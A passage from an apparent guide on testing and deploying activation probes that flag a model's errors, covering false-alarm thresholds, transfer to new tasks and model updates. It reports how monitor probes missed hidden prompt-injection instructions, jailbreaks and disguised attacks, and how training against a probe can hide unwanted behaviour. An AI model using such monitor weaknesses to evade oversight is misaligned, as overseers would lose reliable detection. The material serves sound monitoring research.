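Users may care less about single answers than about whole tasks. Suppose the company's tool marks worksheets of ten problems, and a teacher has to review a worksheet whenever any answer on it raises an alarm. If each correct answer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on a worksheet with ten correct answers is

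$$1-0.95^{10}=0.40$$

So a detector with a 5% false-positive rate sends 40% of perfect worksheets for review. With 20 answers, it would send 64%.

Alarms on the same worksheet probably aren't independent, because its problems may share a topic or a layout. Gao shows that without knowing how the alarms depend on one another, we can only bound the rate for ten answers between 5%, if the alarms always occur together, and 50%, if they never do. Measuring the rate per answer more precisely doesn't narrow this range.

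The company could lower the rate per answer to about 0.5%, which would give 5% per worksheet if alarms were independent. Certifying 0.5% would take at least 598 correct answers. A better approach is to mark 59 whole worksheets, record the highest score among the correct answers on each, and set the threshold at the highest of those 59 scores. This takes a similar amount of marking, about 590 answers, but requires only the worksheets to be independent.

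### A high AUROC and no detections

Gao applied this kind of certified threshold to probes in four settings. One probe recognises high-stakes requests, and another predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request. The third, tested on the AgentDojo benchmark, predicts whether a tool-using model will follow instructions that attackers have hidden in the data it reads. The last predicts whether a model working in a web browser will fail at its task. None of these settings involves ordinary mistakes in answers, but the step from a score to an alarm is the same.

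The table gives results for detectors that combine activations with text features. "Harmless cases" are the independent cases, without the target behaviour, that Gao used to set the thresholds.

| Setting | Harmless cases | AUROC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit | False alarms at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
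| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | – |

No detector met Gao's requirement of an 80% catch rate at both the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits. The browser setting had only 23 harmless cases, and setting a threshold required at least 59 for the 5% limit and 29 for the 10% limit. Gao therefore set no threshold there and didn't count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

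On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922. But at the 5% threshold, which Gao had fixed before running the test, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the model carried out the hidden instructions. At the 10% threshold, it caught four.

Both numbers can be true because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the detection rate under a strict false-alarm limit depends on the few highest-scoring harmless attempts. Suppose 7.8% of harmless attempts score above every harmful one, and the rest score below every harmful one. The AUROC is then 0.922, but no threshold with a false-positive rate under 7.8% catches any harmful attempts.

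The comparison also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the AUROC of 0.922 is for single attempts, while the alarm applies to a case of up to ten attempts at the same task. A case counts towards false alarms if any harmless attempt in it raises one. Gao's main activation probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 by case and caught 2 of the 38 at the 5% limit. Zero out of 38 is also consistent with a true detection rate of up to 9%.

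The main activation probe exceeded the 10% limit on false alarms, raising them on 14 of the 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7% (95% interval 10.6% to 29.3%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of this many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets came from the same benchmark, with the same model and the same kind of attack, but they involved different user tasks, which was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

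The results also varied within the benchmark. At the 5% limit, all the detections came from tasks that used the messaging service Slack. A detector that read only the text had a false-positive rate of 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Activations did help in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text features raised the share caught from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. They added nothing for hidden instructions. Gao also retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A version tuned for the 5% limit did worse than the original, so this kind of retraining isn't reliable.

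Gao labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support because it had 38 harmful cases and the plan required 40. The test covers one attack, four groups of tasks and one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Treating ten attempts as one case is a stress test, and results changed greatly with fewer attempts. Gao had seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal data before analysing that data. The four settings weren't selected at random, so they don't show how often activation detectors fail. Gao also didn't measure the consequences of false alarms.

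The company can check the threshold by setting it on some marked answers and counting the false alarms on others. A random split would miss the problem Gao found, so the company should set the threshold on some topics or sources and test it on the rest. Suppose it sets the threshold on 180 correct answers about prices and distances, then tests it on 180 correct answers that involve unit conversions. A false-positive rate of 5% would produce about nine false alarms. If the company counts thirty, the 5% guarantee doesn't hold for unit conversions.

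## Decide whether to deploy, and recheck afterwards

Suppose the company has marked 500 randomly chosen arithmetic answers and found 50 wrong. The probe it trained on factual questions has an AUROC of 0.62 on these answers, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.71, so it is probably better than chance. Whether it is good enough depends on what the company needs it to do, which someone should have written down before seeing the result.

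### State the required rates first

The requirement should be a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, because an AUROC doesn't determine how many answers the probe will flag. Suppose the company's reviewers can check about 220 of every 1,000 answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, the company could require the probe to catch at least 80% of the wrong ones and flag at most 15% of the correct ones. At those limits, reviewers would check 215 answers per 1,000, of which 80 would be genuine alarms and 135 false ones.

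Google DeepMind set priorities in a similar way for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary requests by 50, the rate of missed attacks by 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions by 2. They then chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error.

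The required rates also imply a minimum AUROC. A probe that catches a share $t$ of wrong answers at a false-positive rate of $f$ catches at least as many at every higher false-positive rate. The area under its curve is therefore at least

$$\text{AUROC}\ge t\,(1-f)$$

For the company, this minimum is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. If the probe's true AUROC is 0.62, no threshold can meet the requirement, whatever the shape of the score distributions. In practice the probe would need an AUROC well above 0.68, for example about 0.91 if the scores of wrong and correct answers follow normal distributions with equal variance.

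### What rules a probe out

Some findings should stop deployment however good the rest of the evidence looks.

| Finding on marked arithmetic answers | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole AUROC interval is below 0.5 | Don't use the probe. Reversing its scores creates a new detector that needs its own test. |
| The probe misses the required true-positive or false-positive rate | Don't use it as the only monitor. |
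| The model's own confidence does as well, and adding the probe doesn't help | Use confidence instead. |
| The probe fails on an important group, such as unit conversions | Exclude that group or check it another way. |
| False alarms exceed the limit on topics that played no part in setting the threshold | Set a new threshold on more varied answers and test it again. |
| There are too few wrong or correct answers to tell | Mark more answers before deciding. |
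| The answers came from an earlier version of the model | Repeat the test on the current version. |

Indirect evidence can show that a probe is unlikely to work on arithmetic, which saves the company from marking answers to test it. But it can't show that a probe is good enough to deploy, because text-only baselines, scores on left-out task families and estimates from unlabelled data all depend on assumptions about arithmetic that only marked answers can test.

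Even where those assumptions seem reasonable, the marked answers should count for more than the forecast. The company used eight other task families to forecast an AUROC of 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.106 for a new family. The 500 marked answers gave 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.044. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives the marked answers nearly six times the weight of the forecast, and a combined estimate of 0.64. The forecast should get even less weight, because arithmetic probably wasn't exchangeable with the other families.

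### The factual probe on arithmetic

Suppose the probe catches 14 of the 50 wrong answers at a threshold that flags 15% of the correct ones. That is 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the company can rule out the required 80%. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because catching 80% of wrong answers would mean flagging about 66% of correct ones if the scores are normally distributed.

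The company shouldn't use this probe as its only monitor. Out of 1,000 answers, 837 would raise no alarm, and 72 of those would be wrong. That is an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 10% for unchecked answers.

The probe could still help decide which answers to review. If reviewers can check a fifth of all answers, they would find about 32% of the errors by checking those with the highest scores, compared with 20% by choosing at random. The model's confidence might work better, and the company can compare the two on the same 500 answers.

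### A guarantee that doesn't carry over

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits the share of errors a detector misses. Azizian and colleagues tested whether it could make probes safe to use on a new task. For each of their seven tasks, they took the probe trained on the other six and tried to miss at most 30% of wrong answers.

With higher scores meaning a greater chance of error, the standard method works as follows.

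1. Take $n$ wrong answers that played no part in training the probe.
2. Choose the largest share of errors that the detector may miss, $\alpha$.
3. Set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score among those answers, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down.
4. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 wrong answers and $\alpha=0.3$, the threshold is the 30th lowest score. If a new wrong answer is exchangeable with those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its score has at most a 30% chance of falling below the threshold.

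Azizian and colleagues also tried a version designed for several tasks. The table restates their results, using "missed" for a wrong answer that the probe accepted as correct.

| Threshold | Wrong answers missed, average | Wrong answers missed, 80th percentile of tests | Correct answers flagged, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 48% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 44% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 76% |

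The standard method met the 30% target on average, but in a fifth of the tests it missed 47% or more of the errors. Its guarantee holds only if the wrong answers on the new task are exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, and errors in arithmetic are not exchangeable with errors in trivia.

The multi-task method stayed below 30% even at the 80th percentile, but it flagged three quarters of the correct answers. At those rates, 1,000 arithmetic answers would produce 91 true alarms and 684 false ones. The method's guarantee holds only if the new task resembles a random draw from the same source as the earlier tasks. Azizian and colleagues created their tasks by randomly splitting datasets into pieces of 1,000 answers, but two pieces of one dataset are far more alike than trivia and arithmetic are.

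They attribute the excess caution to the probe's direction, which no longer matches the new task. Changing the threshold can't fix this mismatch. If the company set its threshold on wrong arithmetic answers, the 30% guarantee would hold, but with an AUROC of 0.62 the probe would flag about 54% of correct answers. Even a useless probe could meet the same guarantee by flagging about 70% of all answers.

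### What better probes and data repaired for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into production, and its experience shows which failures better design can fix. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations, mostly from short inputs. They then tested the probes on inputs of up to a million tokens, conversations that became harmful over several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety measures), and attacks that another model disguised as stories.

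The table gives the share of attacks that each detector missed.

| Detector | Short inputs | Long inputs | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Attention probe using short windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
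| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |

The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averaged over every token. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 0.1% of the average in a 100,000-token input. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but long inputs still diluted the signal. The version with short windows takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal.

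Training on long inputs worked about as well as the short windows but cost 22 times as much. Neither remedy helped much against disguised attacks. The probes still missed more than a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, even though their training data included such conversations.

Fixing one failure could also cause another. A probe that kept the highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned patterns missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. A long input has so many tokens that some will score highly by chance.

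Kramár and colleagues worked on detecting harmful requests, so their remedies might not work for an error detector. But a worked arithmetic solution is much longer than a trivia answer, and its mistake may be in a single step. If the company's probe averages over the whole answer, it would be easy to try short windows instead.

### Retrain the probe or narrow its use

If the probe does poorly, the most direct remedy is to retrain it on arithmetic answers. Probes have generally transferred to mathematics better from other mathematics problems than from factual questions, so the company could start with GSM8K and SVAMP and add some of its own problems. It would then have to test the new probe on newly marked answers.

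A detector trained on some mathematics problems can still do poorly on others. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes to predict from the early part of a solution whether the model would reach the right answer. Standard probes trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an average AUROC of only 0.630 on GSM8K.

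Alternatively, the company can keep its probe and use it only on the kinds of problems where it works. The company would need a rule that sorts problems by their text, such as a list of measurement units that identifies conversions. It could also exclude unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far their activations are from the tested ones, but this wouldn't show that the probe works on the remaining inputs.

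The company must test its rule on fresh answers, because a useless probe can look good on some group by luck. If the 50 errors fall into ten groups of five and the probe flags a random 15% of answers, it has about a 24% chance of catching at least three of the five errors in one or more groups.

### Pass some answers to a stronger checker

A cascade uses a detector that needs little compute to choose which cases to send to one that needs more. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe classifies cases with very low or very high scores, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

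The company's probe is too weak for this to work as well. Suppose a stronger model catches 90% of wrong arithmetic answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's scores. Checking all 1,000 answers would catch 90 of the 100 errors. If the company sent the stronger model only the 500 answers with the highest probe scores, it would catch about 59. If the probe worked as well on arithmetic as it did on factual questions, that number would rise to about 88.

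With an AUROC of 0.62, using the detector to halve the cost of checking would miss about a third of the errors the stronger model could catch. The company would do better to have the stronger model check every arithmetic answer, if it can afford to.

### Other detectors

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, introduced SpikeScore at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Their method relies on an observation that models contradict themselves more in a follow-up conversation when their first answer was wrong. A set of prompts keeps the conversation going until there are 20 answers, and a probe of Azaria and Mitchell's design scores each one. If $S_k$ is the score of answer $k$, then

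$$\text{SpikeScore}=\max_k\left|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}\right|$$

Three scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives zero. The method works only if the probe's scores jump after a wrong answer, but the same score can mean different things on different tasks.

Deng and colleagues used four models and six datasets, including MATH and SVAMP. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the other five.

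| Detector | Average AUROC on other datasets, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0.57–0.58 |
| Best method that needs no training | 0.65–0.70 |
| ICR Probe, another trained detector | 0.74–0.75 |
| SpikeScore | 0.75–0.79 |

SpikeScore was clearly better than the probe alone, but on two of the models it scored less than 0.01 higher than ICR Probe. A version that replaced the trained probe with an existing score that needs no labels still reached 0.72 to 0.76.

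Deng and colleagues also prove that a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a correct one at least 77.5% of the time. The proof assumes that wrong answers score on average more than twice as high as correct ones, and that the scores vary only within a certain limit. These conditions held on their datasets, but the company couldn't check them for arithmetic without marked answers.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would fall short of the company's requirement. If its scores were normally distributed, it would catch about 54% of errors at a false-positive rate of 15%. SpikeScore also needs 19 more answers from the model for each check, so it may cost more than asking a stronger model to solve the problem again.

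Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to give the probe information about the model's output probabilities. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) added four or five features of this kind to 4,096 activation values and trained random forests, which combine many decision trees. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on question answering, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

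AUROC rose in 32 of 36 transfers. With Llama 2, a detector trained on reading comprehension (SQuAD) improved from 0.67 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.80 of one trained on TriviaQA itself. But the four transfers that got worse all either had SWAG as the target or shared the same source. Ha and Vo found that the detectors sometimes gave the added features too little weight compared with the thousands of activation values. The company could avoid this by fitting a small model to only the probe's score and a few confidence features. It could then check that this model beats confidence alone.

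Bakker and Louizos changed what the probe reads. They chose 300 example problems, called anchors, and measured the angle between the model's activations on a new solution and its activations on each anchor:

$$\text{angle}(u,v)=\arccos\left(\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are activations concatenated across all layers. A probe trained on these 300 angles scored 0.753 when moved from MATH to GSM8K, compared with 0.630 for the standard probe. Both datasets are mathematical, so the result doesn't show that anchors would help a probe trained on trivia transfer to a new task.

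The angles also let a probe trained on one model be used on another of a different size. Probes trained on MATH with other models scored 0.705 on GSM8K. But on GPT-OSS-20B, a transferred MATH probe scored 0.524 on MATH problems, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored about 0.785. The company would have to test an anchored probe on marked arithmetic answers, as it would any other probe.

### When the model changes

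A probe that passes these tests can fail after the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then updated the models and retested the same probes. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a model ought to refuse a prompt.

Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

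| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | 1–3% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

The figures cover 2,520 cases, but many are the same update tested at a different layer or on a slightly different probe. The 720 LoRA cases come from only three kinds of fine-tuning on two models. They show that fine-tuning can easily damage a probe, but give only a rough idea of how often it will.

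The damage also depended on what the probe detected, with large falls in 57% of cases for personal information and 8% for refusal. A small fall in AUROC could accompany a larger practical loss. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median loss in the true-positive rate was about 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 1%.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those base models. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the dataset behind Duan's refusal probes, which were also the most stable in Duan's study. The two results, which seem to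 conflict, may therefore both show that this particular signal survives training well.

Tsatsos also found that the threshold which caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark.

Model updates pose a further problem for error detectors because they can change which answers are wrong. A harmful prompt remains harmful after an update, but a better model makes fewer mistakes and perhaps different ones. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* tested this more directly in 2026 by reusing correctness probes on later versions of a model still in training. One probe design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 through the final version, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

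*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a model is trained to lower the score of an unchanged probe, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The company shouldn't use its detector's score as a training signal and then rely on the same detector.

### Predict the damage and repair it

Duan tried to predict which probes an update would damage, using information available before testing them on the updated model. That information included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC, and how far apart its two classes were.

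The predictions had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual changes in AUROC, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. The advantage was smallest, only 0.03, when the predictor hadn't seen the updated model. The predictions could help someone with hundreds of probes decide which to test first, but a company with one probe can simply test it.

Duan also repaired damaged probes without new labels by running the old and new models on the same text and fitting a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations onto the old ones. The original probe then takes $Ah$ as input instead of the new activation $h$.

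In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. That standard is fairly lenient, but the results were often much better. For example, probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Matching each new activation with the wrong old one made the probes worse, so the method needed the correct pairs.

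To keep this option open, the company should store several thousand questions and answers, with their activations, before each update. Realignment can convert the new model's activations to the form the old probe was trained on, but the company still has to mark a sample of new answers to check whether the probe detects the new model's mistakes. Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes also degraded less than standard ones after fine-tuning, but they tested this only on safety prompts.

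### Changes that don't touch the weights

The software that runs a model can slightly change its activations when it groups requests into batches or rounds numbers to a set precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changed a probe's sentiment and spam classifications.

When a probe read the last token of the prompt, rounding changed only 0.076% of verdicts. During generation, rounding sometimes changed the text the model wrote, and 12.9% of verdicts changed when it did, compared with at most 0.15% when the text stayed the same. The changed verdicts were for examples that already scored very close to the threshold, and the AUROC barely changed.

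After a change of this kind, the company can run the probe on stored answers and compare each verdict with the one from before the change. It should feed the model the same text both times, or it won't be able to tell changes in the probe's behaviour from changes in the answers.

### A schedule for checks after launch

Suppose the company trains a new probe on word problems, confirms on fresh answers that it meets the requirement, and puts it into use. A reasonable schedule would be:

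| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every week | Compare the flag rate and the distribution of scores with those at launch. This needs no marking. |
| Every month for three months, then every quarter | Mark 200 random answers, including ones that raised no alarm. |
| Before releasing a fine-tuned or new model | Mark 500 of its answers and set the threshold again. Realign or retrain the probe if it fails. |
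| After quantisation | Compare verdicts on stored answers and mark 200 new ones. |
| After a change of batch size, precision or hardware | Compare verdicts on stored answers. Mark new ones if more than about 1% of verdicts change. |
| When users send a new kind of problem, or the prompt, answer format or typical length changes | Treat it as a new target task. |
| After a large change in the flag rate, or several reports of missed errors | Mark 200 recent answers straight away, plus extra ones from the affected group. |
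| After anyone trains the model on the probe's scores | Stop relying on the probe until a new test on marked answers. |

The weekly comparison can't replace the marked samples, since the flag rate can stay the same while the probe stops catching errors.

A sample of 200 contains about 20 errors, enough to notice a serious decline. If the company investigates whenever the probe catches fewer than 13 of 20, a probe that still catches 80% of errors will trigger an investigation 3% of the time, and one that has fallen to 50% will trigger one 87% of the time. A probe that has fallen to 70% will trigger one only 23% of the time, so the company should also add up the results of several samples to detect smaller declines.

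The schedule includes six regular samples in the first year, and a probe that still works has about an 18% chance of failing at least one of them. If a sample fails, the company should therefore mark several hundred more answers. Until it has the result, it can send every arithmetic answer to the stronger checker.
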